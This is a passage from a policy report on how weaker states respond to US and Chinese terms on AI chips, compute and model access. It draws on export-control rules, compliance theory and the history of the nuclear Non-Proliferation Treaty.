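# How weaker states respond to imposed and negotiated terms on AI chips, computing power and model access

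## What is being bargained over, and what counts as imposed

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips that very few companies can design or make. Nearly all of those companies are American or depend on American technology, so the United States can decide which other countries get the chips, which can rent time on them, and which can use the AI models trained on them. China can do the same with its own products, on a smaller scale. This report calls these two the *leading states* and every other state a *non-leading state*, whether it buys computing power, hosts it or supplies parts of the chip industry.

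Some non-leading states are large and rich. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts France and Canada as states without a frontier developer, because the models of Mistral AI and Cohere fall below the frontier on estimated training compute. Such governments have to accept models from foreign companies they can neither license nor tax.

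Leading states attach conditions to the AI chips, computing power and model access they supply. Some recipients negotiate these conditions, while others learn of them only when the supplier officially publishes them. It is unclear whether this difference changes what recipients then do, or whether imposed terms lead to more evasion than negotiated ones.

### Who makes the chips and who has them

A developer trains a model by feeding it large quantities of data and adjusting its internal numbers, the *weights*, until its outputs improve. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Leading developers increased the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), a rule that capped chip exports to most countries. The rule was issued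 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) estimates that the computing power needed for any given level of capability halves about every eight months. A state with modest hardware can therefore reach last year's frontier, but the current frontier keeps getting more expensive, and serving a model to millions of users also takes chips. Egan cites Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, who is famous for doing more with less. Liang said his company's problem was never money but the bans on chip shipments.

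An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and advanced packaging that connects the two. All of these inputs are scarce, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks who consumes each one. The American company Nvidia designs chips but owns no factory to make them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Much of the memory comes from South Korea. The United States therefore sets the terms for goods that are mostly made elsewhere.

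The same index puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures all chips against Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia supplied over 60% of that capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a data centre in a non-leading state may well belong to one of them.

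Suppliers have leverage even over states that already own a lot of hardware, because a country that cannot buy new chips falls behind within a year or two. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the doubling time of newly sold capacity at nine months, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole stock in the Stanford index.

### How a US export control works

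BIS gives each controlled product a number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The agency sets thresholds using *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

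Licensing terms also depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups: D:5 holds those under a US arms embargo, including China; D:1 and D:4 hold others that concern the US government; and A:5 and A:6 hold partners. An *export licence* is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country, and the country's group largely determines the default decision. Under the rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), applications for D:5 countries or Macau faced a presumption of denial, while those for other destinations that needed a licence had a presumption of approval. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) switched certain chips for China to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. One condition limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume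 that goes to US customers, and another requires the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

An export licence does not guarantee that chips will be delivered. Nvidia obtained US licences to sell its H200 chip to China but had not shipped any by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. US regulators wanted the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

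The controls also depend on who the user is. Chinese companies have bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in third countries, so since November 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has looked at where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters as well as where the chips go. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) restated that a Chinese-owned firm needs a licence wherever it is located. Other controls depend on what the buyer does with the chips, and the licence rule of November 2026 extended these to data centres that sell large amounts of remote access to Chinese companies. Exporters have to check buyers against a list of warning signs. US officials can also visit a site abroad, though in practice they need the host government's cooperation.

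Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the US also claims control over goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment, even a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and sells to a third country. Advanced chip plants everywhere use American software and machines, so the rule covers practically every leading AI chip. When BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on a restricted list in October 2023, foreign foundries needed a US licence before they could send those firms chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. The November 2026 rule rescinded most of the January 2025 caps but kept the worldwide scope of the product rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls a major development.

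The importing country's government has little role in this chain. US rules bind exporters, resellers and data centre operators, including those abroad, even if the host government has not signed any agreement. That government can decide whether to help enforce the rules by inspecting cargo, sharing company records, or prosecuting a reseller who broke US law but perhaps no local law.

### What a state might want, and what China can sell it

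Chips in a state's own data centres give it the most control, since they keep working after a quarrel with the supplier. *Remote access*, the use of chips in a foreign data centre over a network, requires less capital and no chip imports, but the provider can end it within a day. *Model access* means the use of a finished model, usually through its developer's online interface. The developer can also end this overnight, unless it has published the model's weights. Once weights are published, nobody can recall them, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy of the model.

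A state's *outside option* is what it could obtain if it refused the leading state's terms or lost the deal. For most states that means China, whose offer gets weaker as one moves from models to hardware. DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories publish the weights of strong models, which can be downloaded without using up factory capacity. Remote access to Chinese chips is newer. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Because Huawei is short of chips, it benefits from being able to serve foreign customers while keeping the hardware.

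The main problem with the chips themselves is supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is under 4% of Nvidia's output, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimate. High-bandwidth memory limits production, and if Huawei relied only on Chinese-made memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 production, all countries outside China would together get 88,000 H100-equivalents. That is about the capacity of one large data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000.

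Huawei's own statements are consistent with this. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 17 September 2026) reported that the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. In June, its regional cloud chief had said it was considering Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). But also on 17 September, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion (Pan, Hall and colleagues, 2026, *Huawei fordert Nvidia mit neuen KI-Chips heraus*). Xu added that limited volumes do go to some countries where demand is especially strong, so Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* goes too far in taking his remarks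 to mean no foreign sales at all.

Some buyers don't need the most powerful chips. The Ascend 950 does about half the arithmetic of an H100, but at an assumed price of $20,000, its better variant offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's far stronger B300. Bandwidth often matters most when a model answers users' questions. A threat to switch to Chinese chips is therefore believable from a government that wants to run a public-service chatbot on a few thousand chips, but mostly bluff from one that wants a frontier training cluster, at least until Chinese memory production catches up.

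### Kinds of terms

*Imposed terms* are conditions that a leading state sets without the consent of the state they bind. In an *agreement under threat*, the weaker state signs to avoid a penalty, such as a tariff. *Negotiated terms* are conditions that a state accepts in exchange for something it values, after bargaining that changed their content. *Strategic integration* also ties the state's investment, firms and security policy to the leading state's, so that it would lose much more than the chips if it broke the terms.

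| | Who drafted the terms? | Did bargaining change them? | What does the state get? | What does leaving cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed terms | The leading state | No | Only the access that the terms leave open | That access |
| Agreement under threat | Mostly the leading state | Little | Relief from the penalty | The penalty comes back |
| Negotiated terms | Both sides | Yes | Chips or another benefit it sought | That benefit |
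| Strategic integration | Both sides, often with their companies | Yes | Supply, plus a place in the leading state's industry | Investments, contracts and security ties as well as chips |

The bargaining question is the hardest to answer from outside, because governments rarely publish early drafts. Real arrangements also fall between the rows. In 2024 BIS began allowing trusted foreign data centres to receive chips without a licence for each shipment, provided the host country assured Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A government that gives this assurance consents to a scheme Washington designed, so the arrangement is closer to imposed terms than to negotiated ones, though it offers a reward for signing up. The labels apply to terms rather than countries, since a state can hold a negotiated investment deal and face an imposed licence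 requirement at the same time.

### Kinds of response

*Compliance* is conduct that matches the terms, so a promise to comply or a new law that nobody enforces falls short of it. Some governments intend to comply but lack the customs officers or legal powers to do so. This is *compliance without capacity*, and to US officials it can look the same as bad faith. *Protest* is open objection, and a state can protest while complying fully. Protest sometimes works. Partners and industry objected to the January 2025 caps, and four months later the new administration announced that it would not enforce them.

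*Hedging* means complying while building or buying alternatives that would reduce dependence on the leading state. China, itself a target of US controls, has hedged about as far as a state can. Xu told reporters that China could not accept others deciding whether to sell it chips, and that the way forward was complete self-sufficiency, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. *Exit* means openly giving up the deal and taking the outside option.

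*Evasion* is conduct that breaks the terms. In *evasion by firms*, companies move or use chips against the rules and the government fails to stop them. In *evasion by the state*, officials arrange it or knowingly let it through. When a Chinese company's subsidiary buys servers in a third country, the host government may know nothing about it. Counting such purchases as defiance by the host would make any major trading hub look defiant.

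### The selection problem

Suppose states with negotiated terms do turn out to behave better. The terms may have had nothing to do with it.

Political scientists met this problem when studying Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a state promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions than non-signatories. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalyzed the same data, covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, to examine the timing. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before signature. For those four years, their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. The Fund urged countries to sign once they were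 ready, so the signature mostly recorded a change that had already happened. Once von Stein corrected for causes that nobody can measure directly, such as political will, the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that the bias was real but disputed the conclusion. They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening does not show that the constraint is absent.

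von Stein compares the situation to a drug trial in which patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. With chips the doctor chooses too, and tends to prefer the healthy. The January 2025 rule told officials to weigh the sensitivity of the destination, and it aimed to steer large clusters towards places with a low risk of diversion. Egan picks six candidates for American partnerships partly on their "alignment potential". Rich states also have investment to offer in return. Friendly and wealthy governments would probably have given Washington less trouble under any terms, and they are the ones that get the good terms.

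The bias can also run the other way. Egan also wants safeguards in the deals with Gulf states because they have the money and energy to build frontier-scale sites that could overtake America's. Where US officials bargain hardest with the states that worry them most, a simple comparison would make negotiation look worse than it is.

With so few cases, no statistical correction will settle the matter. It helps to follow a single state through a change in its terms, while its wealth and relations with other states stay roughly the same, and ask whether it did anything under the deal that it wasn't already doing. The comparison should start before the deal is signed. The Fund generally expected members to lift their restrictions first, so some of the improvement that von Stein found may have been made to meet that expectation. A government that tightens its customs checks to win a chip deal has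 likewise responded to the offer, even if nothing changes on the day it signs.

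## Why weaker states keep or break terms they did not choose: theory and general evidence

The states that get good terms differ from those that don't, and the terms differ too. A government that bargains usually gets the demands reduced, so states might comply better with negotiated terms simply because those terms require less. Political scientists have debated such problems for decades, mostly in relation to treaties on arms, trade and pollution. Very little of their evidence concerns chips, and some of it applies poorly to them.

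### What it means to impose a rule

Political scientists use the word *regime* for the rules and shared expectations that guide states' conduct on one issue, such as trade or the ozone layer. Young (1982), in *Regime dynamics*, sorted regimes by origin into spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, defined the three more closely. In a spontaneous order, expectations converge without anyone planning it. In a negotiated order, the parties bargain at length and write down what they can all accept. In an imposed order, one powerful state or a small coalition induces the others to accept the arrangement it prefers. This last category includes a licensing rule that a government never signed and, arguably, a pact that it signed to escape a tariff. Levy and colleagues also warn that a single case is likely to contain elements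 of all three.

Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, further blurs the line between imposed and negotiated terms by arguing that states agree even to an imposed regime, but that powerful actors limit their options. The terms favour whichever side needs the agreement less, so a government with a second supplier should get better terms from the first. This account fits chip deals well but export controls less well, because Keohane compares states to customers who can always decline to buy, and no government can decline a US licensing rule.

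A state can willingly sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than before. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains this through "go-it-alone power", the ability of strong states to proceed without the others. Suppose a country values the status quo at 5, joining a new arrangement at 4 and being excluded from it at 2. The country would prefer no change, but if the strong states can go ahead without it, the status quo is no longer an option, and it joins because membership is better than exclusion. One of Gruber's main examples is Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had got one.

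Chip deals can have the same structure. A few years ago, almost any country outside an embargo could buy the best AI chips on the open market. A government that now accepts inspections and investment conditions to get them may sign willingly and still be worse off than before. It will probably comply as long as exclusion looks worse, but it has little reason to stay in the deal once a comparable supplier appears.

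### Dependence as leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how Nazi Germany drew the smaller economies of south-eastern Europe into its trade. Hirschman argued that a country gains influence from its ability to interrupt trade, and that this influence grows with how much its partner gains from the trade and how hard the trade is to replace. Germany paid well for the region's farm goods, which gave local exporters a reason to oppose any break with Berlin. By this logic, a state may find generous terms harder to break than harsh ones. A large data centre built with American chips, for example, creates local owners, contractors and customers who would all lose if the state broke the terms.

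Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), applied the argument to networks rather than pairs of countries. When most transactions run through a few hubs, a state with legal power over a hub can monitor the traffic or cut others off from the hub. Nvidia, TSMC and a few equipment makers are hubs of this kind in the chip industry, and the foreign direct product rule gives the US government legal power over those outside the United States.

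But governments don't fully control the companies that own the hubs. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) treats leading AI firms as independent centres of power. One of its examples is CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming interface, which most AI developers use as their standard. CUDA also adds to the dependence that Hirschman described, since a country that switches to Chinese chips may have to rework its software too. Weymouth argues that states respond by forming "techno-blocs", in which members contribute inputs and relax barriers in exchange for markets and advanced technology. Even powerful states need partners, because computing power, talent, energy and capital are spread around the world. So a non-leading state with cheap electricity has some leverage, and it can belong to several blocs at once. The essay interprets recent policy and does not test whether bloc members keep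 their terms.

A state that both leading states want as a partner may do best by waiting. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) identifies a pattern in which South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with one power on some matters only, and act as go-betweens on AI rules. Staying ambiguous has value because early commitment can lock a country into technology or regulation that later loses out. But Tran picked countries with both technical capacity and room for manoeuvre. A poorer state may gain nothing by delaying, because the leading states may not be seeking its commitment.

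### Breach by accident or by design

Realists have traditionally argued that states keep their promises as long as doing so serves their interests. Chayes and Chayes (1993) replied in *On Compliance* that nobody can test this claim, or the opposite claim that nearly all states keep nearly all their promises, because nobody knows how to count compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Chayes and Chayes chose to assume that states generally tend to comply, because they wanted to find ways to improve compliance. Simmons, in a review of the field, notes that some major realists also thought compliance with international law was fairly widespread.

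Part of the case that states tend to comply with treaties is that officials have no time to recalculate the value of each one, so they follow the rules unless something important changes. More of the case rests on consent. International law binds states only to what they accept, and long negotiations shape a treaty to fit the parties' interests and sometimes change how the parties see those interests. Negotiators also get attached to their work. Many of the officials at the early meetings of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, had drafted its text and would have found it embarrassing to break. Finally, governments feel some duty to keep their promises.

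Hardly any of this applies to imposed terms. The host country's ministries did not help draft a foreign licensing rule, their government did not promise to follow it, and it enters local officials' routines only if somebody writes it into local law. Chayes and Chayes argue that where breaches are endemic, the real problem is probably that the bargain neglected the interests of those who have to live under it. This implies that states will evade imposed terms more than negotiated ones, but the article does not test this.

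Chayes and Chayes think few treaty breaches are deliberate. Treaty language leaves gaps, and governments use them. GATT prohibited import quotas, so lawyers for the Nixon administration devised an arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. New obligations also take years to carry out, and many governments lack the means to do so. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report it without technical help.

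A government's capacity matters most when a treaty binds governments but regulates what companies do. Any government can stop its own nuclear tests, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to pass laws, hire inspectors and change what power companies and drivers do. Export controls need similar laws and inspections, and even rich states with every reason to enforce them have failed. United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany.

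Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but argue that this tells us little, because states tend to choose treaties they can keep. They imagine a school-board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts in the district that cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras there may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues care about a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

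Their model has two countries that each start with a 100% tariff and are tempted to cheat on any agreed cut. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each side punishes cheating by raising its own tariff again. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, and permanent punishment can sustain a cut of up to about 37%. The punishment doesn't have to be fair, or proportionate to the harm done, as long as the cheater loses at least as much as it would gain by cheating.

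The history that Downs and colleagues review mostly fits their argument. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms treaty, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, so keeping to it took little effort. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When governments deepened the trade rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic. Rich countries that could have monitored their fishing fleets let them ignore catch limits because other fleets were doing the same, so a lack of capacity doesn't easily explain these violations.

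Some cases fit this view poorly. The arms cuts at the end of the Cold War were deep and had no enforcement provisions, although they came as the Soviet system was collapsing. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

The same chip rule can demand little of one country and a lot of another. A ban on reselling advanced servers to Chinese buyers costs almost nothing in a country without a server trade, but a good deal in a port that depends on re-exports. Better compliance in the first country therefore does not show that its government has a better attitude. Comparisons of negotiated with imposed terms can mislead in the same way because, as Chayes and Chayes observe, states that doubt their ability to comply may settle for looser obligations, which are easier to keep.

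The dispute also affects what a leading state should do about a breach. Money and training would help more than threats if a host country's customs service cannot trace servers, but they won't help much if the government would rather not trace them. A government that profits from the trade also has good reason to claim that it can't trace the servers.

### Does having a say change behaviour?

States that consent to terms also tend to be friendlier and to face milder terms, so the effect of consent itself is easier to isolate in a laboratory. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman did this in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The players then voted on a rule that penalised anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. A computer decided at random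 whether to honour the vote and, if it did not, decided at random whether to apply the rule. Some groups played under a rule they had chosen, and others under an identical rule that the computer had picked for them.

The rule raised cooperation roughly 40% more when the players had chosen it. A difference remained among people who had voted the same way, so cooperative people voting for cooperative rules can't fully explain the result. This is probably the cleanest evidence that choosing a rule changes how people behave under it.

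The experiment was very different from a chip deal. Its players had equal votes on a rule that applied equally to all of them, and nobody could hide a defection from the computer. In a chip deal, a non-leading state bargains with a much stronger partner over limits that fall mainly on itself. The minister who negotiates the terms is also not the person who would divert the chips, so any effect of consent has to pass from the minister to customs officers, and then to traders who had no vote.

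Loans from the International Monetary Fund more closely resemble the relation between a leading state and a non-leading one. A government in financial trouble needs money, and the Fund pays it out in instalments as the government meets conditions such as budget targets. Governments have often failed to meet these conditions. By the early 2000s the Fund was stressing *ownership*, meaning that a country's officials willingly take responsibility for a programme and believe it serves the country.

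*What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (Ivanova, Mayer, Mourmouras and colleagues, 2003) compared how far governments had carried out IMF-supported programmes. Domestic politics explained most of the variation. Programmes did worse where special interests were strong in parliament, the government lacked cohesion or the bureaucracy was ineffective. Neither the extent of the IMF's conditions nor the effort it put in made a material difference.

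These results support the idea that terms work when the people who have to carry them out want them to work. They give less support to the idea that negotiation produces this willingness, since a government may want the reforms before talks begin. Willingness, or "ownership", is also hard to measure independently, and inferring it from the fact that a government kept its promises makes the explanation circular.

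Among the IMF's lending practices, payment by instalments applies best to AI chips. A leading state that delivers chips in batches can hold back the next batch, much as the IMF can withhold its next payment. Monitoring applies least well, because the IMF can look up any borrower's budget deficit, while no government publishes the number of chips smuggled out of its country.

### Threats against friends, and friends who trade anyway

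Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) tries to explain why governments are quickest to use sanctions against adversaries, yet get the least from them. Drezner's explanation is *conflict expectations*. A target that expects more quarrels with the same opponent fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next one, so it holds out even when this does it serious harm. A friendly target worries less about this and gives way more easily. Drezner tested the idea on statistical data about past sanctions and on Russia's pressure on other former Soviet republics in the 1990s. The idea also fits the success of American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which stopped building nuclear reprocessing facilities in the 1970s, as Chayes and Chayes mention.

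In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Drezner pointed out that a threat that works never becomes a sanction, so a list of sanctions is weighted towards cases where the target refused to give in. Anyone who judges chip controls only by the restrictions that took effect will miss the governments that changed course in response to a threat alone.

This evidence suggests that America's partners will readily give in to threats over chips. But even when a government concedes, its traders may not comply. Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) studies third countries that keep trading with the target of American sanctions. Some governments prop up the target for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. In other cases companies trade for profit, often from countries on good terms with Washington. Dubai's trade with Iran is a prominent example. Traders in such places have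 good commercial links with both sides, and American officials hesitate to punish a government they need for other things.

Drezner and Early can both be right, because Drezner looks at what governments concede and Early looks at where goods go. A friendly government might sign everything Washington proposes and still host a busy re-export trade. Unlike most goods in that trade, advanced chips come from very few companies, so suppliers could in principle track them. But they are also unusually small and valuable for their weight, which makes them attractive to smugglers.

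### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a weaker state gains *G* = 2 from evasion, in trade that it would otherwise lose. Compliance costs it *C* = 1, mostly for inspectors and paperwork. If the leading state catches it evading, which happens with probability *p*, the weaker state loses *L* = 10. Compliance leaves it with −1, while evasion leaves it with 2 − 10*p* on average. It therefore complies when −1 is greater than 2 − 10*p*, or when *p* is above (*G* + *C*)/*L* = 0.3.

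| Situation | *G* + *C* | Loss if caught | The state complies if the chance of detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Penalty, plus a benefit of 5 that is lost on discovery | 3 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Penalty only, with an outside option that softens it | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Both the benefit and the outside option | 3 | 11 | 0.27 |
| Penalty only, but compliance costs 4 instead of 1 | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |

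Suppose the leading state detects evasion a quarter of the time. The penalty alone would not secure compliance, but adding the benefit, perhaps a jointly owned data centre, would. If the weaker state could also replace part of the lost supply with Chinese chips, the deal would narrowly fail. The last row illustrates the argument of Downs and colleagues that deeper terms need either better detection or a heavier loss.

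The benefit helps only if the leading state would really withdraw it. If the chips are already running in the host's own buildings, or the host is too important a military partner to punish, the extra 5 no longer counts and the threshold returns to 0.3.

The formula does not include who drafted the terms, so in this model negotiating them improves compliance only if doing so lowers *C* or raises *L*. Bargaining might remove the most expensive inspections, which would lower *C*, or breaking a promise might damage the state's reputation with other partners, which would raise *L*.

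The larger weakness is the assumption that a government decides whether evasion takes place, when in the chip trade a company usually does. Suppose a government gains nothing from evasion and would like to stop it. Enforcement costs it 1, and it loses 10 if the leading state discovers smuggling on its territory. With poor inspectors, enforcement might lower the chance of discovery only from 0.40 to 0.35, saving the government 0.5 on average. That is less than enforcement costs, so it does nothing. With good inspectors, who could lower the chance to 0.10, it would save 3 on average and would enforce.

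A heavier penalty can give a weaker state more reason to try to enforce the terms, but it can also make the deal not worth keeping. If the penalty is a loss of 30, even the government with poor inspectors is better off by 1.5 if it tries. But it still expects to lose 10.5 on average because of companies it cannot see, so it may prefer to give up the deal. Enforcement can also backfire, because a customs service that searches harder finds more smuggling. If the leading state treats each seizure as proof of weak border controls, the government does better by not searching.

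One solution is to penalize the companies. Downs and colleagues describe how this worked with oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where few people were watching, and ships discharged at least three times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks instead. Port inspectors can check a tank or ask for its certificate, and the port can detain a ship without the tanks, which costs the operator about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

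US chip controls already bind companies directly, and refusing further supplies would hurt a large data centre operator at least as much as detention hurts a shipowner. It's less clear that the method works on smugglers. A tanker is too valuable to abandon and has to call at a port sooner or later, whereas a shell company set up to buy one batch of servers costs very little to close, and its owners can open another under a different name.

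## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: a bargain led by two superpowers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its more than 180 other members to acquire any. No other agreement has held so many states to openly unequal terms on a dangerous technology for so long. Governments have declassified many of the diplomatic cables from the treaty's early years, so historians can often establish who threatened whom and when, which is rarely possible with chip deals.

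### What the superpowers wrote and what others changed

Ireland and other states had called for a non-proliferation treaty since the 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union began drafting one only in the mid-1960s because they took longer to decide how much the spread of nuclear weapons threatened them (Gibbons, 2021). In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to the disarmament committee they jointly chaired in Geneva. The drafts bound members permanently and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The article on inspections was blank because the two governments had not yet agreed on it.

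The other governments then bargained over the draft. It recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Mexico pressed for it to require advanced states to help others use that energy. The disarmament pledge moved from the preamble into an article of its own. Italy and West Germany objected to the treaty's unlimited term, and the superpowers cut it to 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend the treaty.

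Nobody managed to change the basic division. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The United Nations' *Treaty Text* (2010) sets out these main obligations:

| Article | Who has the obligation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Give nuclear weapons to nobody, and help no other state to make them |
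| II | All other members | Do not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | All other members; every member when it exports | Accept inspections of all nuclear material; export such material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under inspection |
| IV | All members | Respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and share technology for it where possible |
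| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections and also audits each state's nuclear material. This system, known as *safeguards*, lets inspectors test whether a state keeps its promise under Article II. Article VI has no deadline or inspectors, so the nuclear powers can put off their side of the bargain much more easily.

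The weaker states had won the treaty's 25-year limit when both superpowers needed their signatures, and it gave them a second chance to bargain in 1995. By then the Soviet Union was gone. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the extension, argues that the superpowers' rivalry had given reluctant states room to evade pressure, and that its end let the United States push harder. American diplomats lobbied governments around the world, and the State Department offered Pacific island leaders flights to New York, with instructions on how to vote. Members extended the treaty indefinitely and without preconditions, although many considered it unjust.

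### Collusion and consent

One common account of the treaty is the "grand bargain", in which most states gave up the bomb in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. In another, the treaty is a cartel of nuclear powers. Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine the two in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They argue that most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, and that the superpowers colluded to stop the few states that wanted the bomb anyway.

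A simple example shows why the argument needs both parts. Suppose stopping one determined state takes 5 units of resources, and each superpower would commit up to 40 units to keep the world free of new nuclear powers. One superpower acting alone would stop at most 8 states, and two sharing the effort would stop up to 16. If 50 states held out, stopping them would take 250 units, far more than the 80 the two would commit together, so coercion is feasible only when most states consent. Both superpowers also have to take part, since one that restrained its own allies while its rival armed others would end up worse off.

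Coe and Vaynman support this with the negotiating record and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They trace the collusion to each superpower's trouble with a newly nuclear ally, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks Moscow was mainly worried about West Germany, and that once each superpower could destroy the other, both needed to stabilise Europe. If that is right, joint enforcement depended on an unusual military balance and will be hard to reproduce.

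Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons already seems to be getting harder. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that US non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective as the balance of power worsens, American politics polarises and US legitimacy declines. A January 2026 Quincy Institute brief likewise argues that rivalry among the great powers has weakened the tools that kept other states from building nuclear weapons.

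For most members, though, enforcement hardly mattered. They had no weapons programme and no means to start one, so the treaty required little of them and gave them some assurance about their neighbours. Downs and colleagues would say these states complied because complying was easy. States that could have built a bomb are a better test of whether enforcement matters.

### Three governments that ratified under threat

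Italy, Japan and South Korea signed the treaty but delayed ratifying it, the step that would make it binding on them. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses declassified cables to work out why all three ratified in 1975 and 1976.

Washington had co-written the treaty but had done little to hurry them. In 1969 President Nixon ordered that there be no "arm twisting" over ratification. In January 1972 he went further and told the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan could take its time, which would keep any potential enemy concerned. Nixon then asked Sato to forget the remark. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, privately confirmed the advice a year later, while the State Department continued to recommend ratification half-heartedly.

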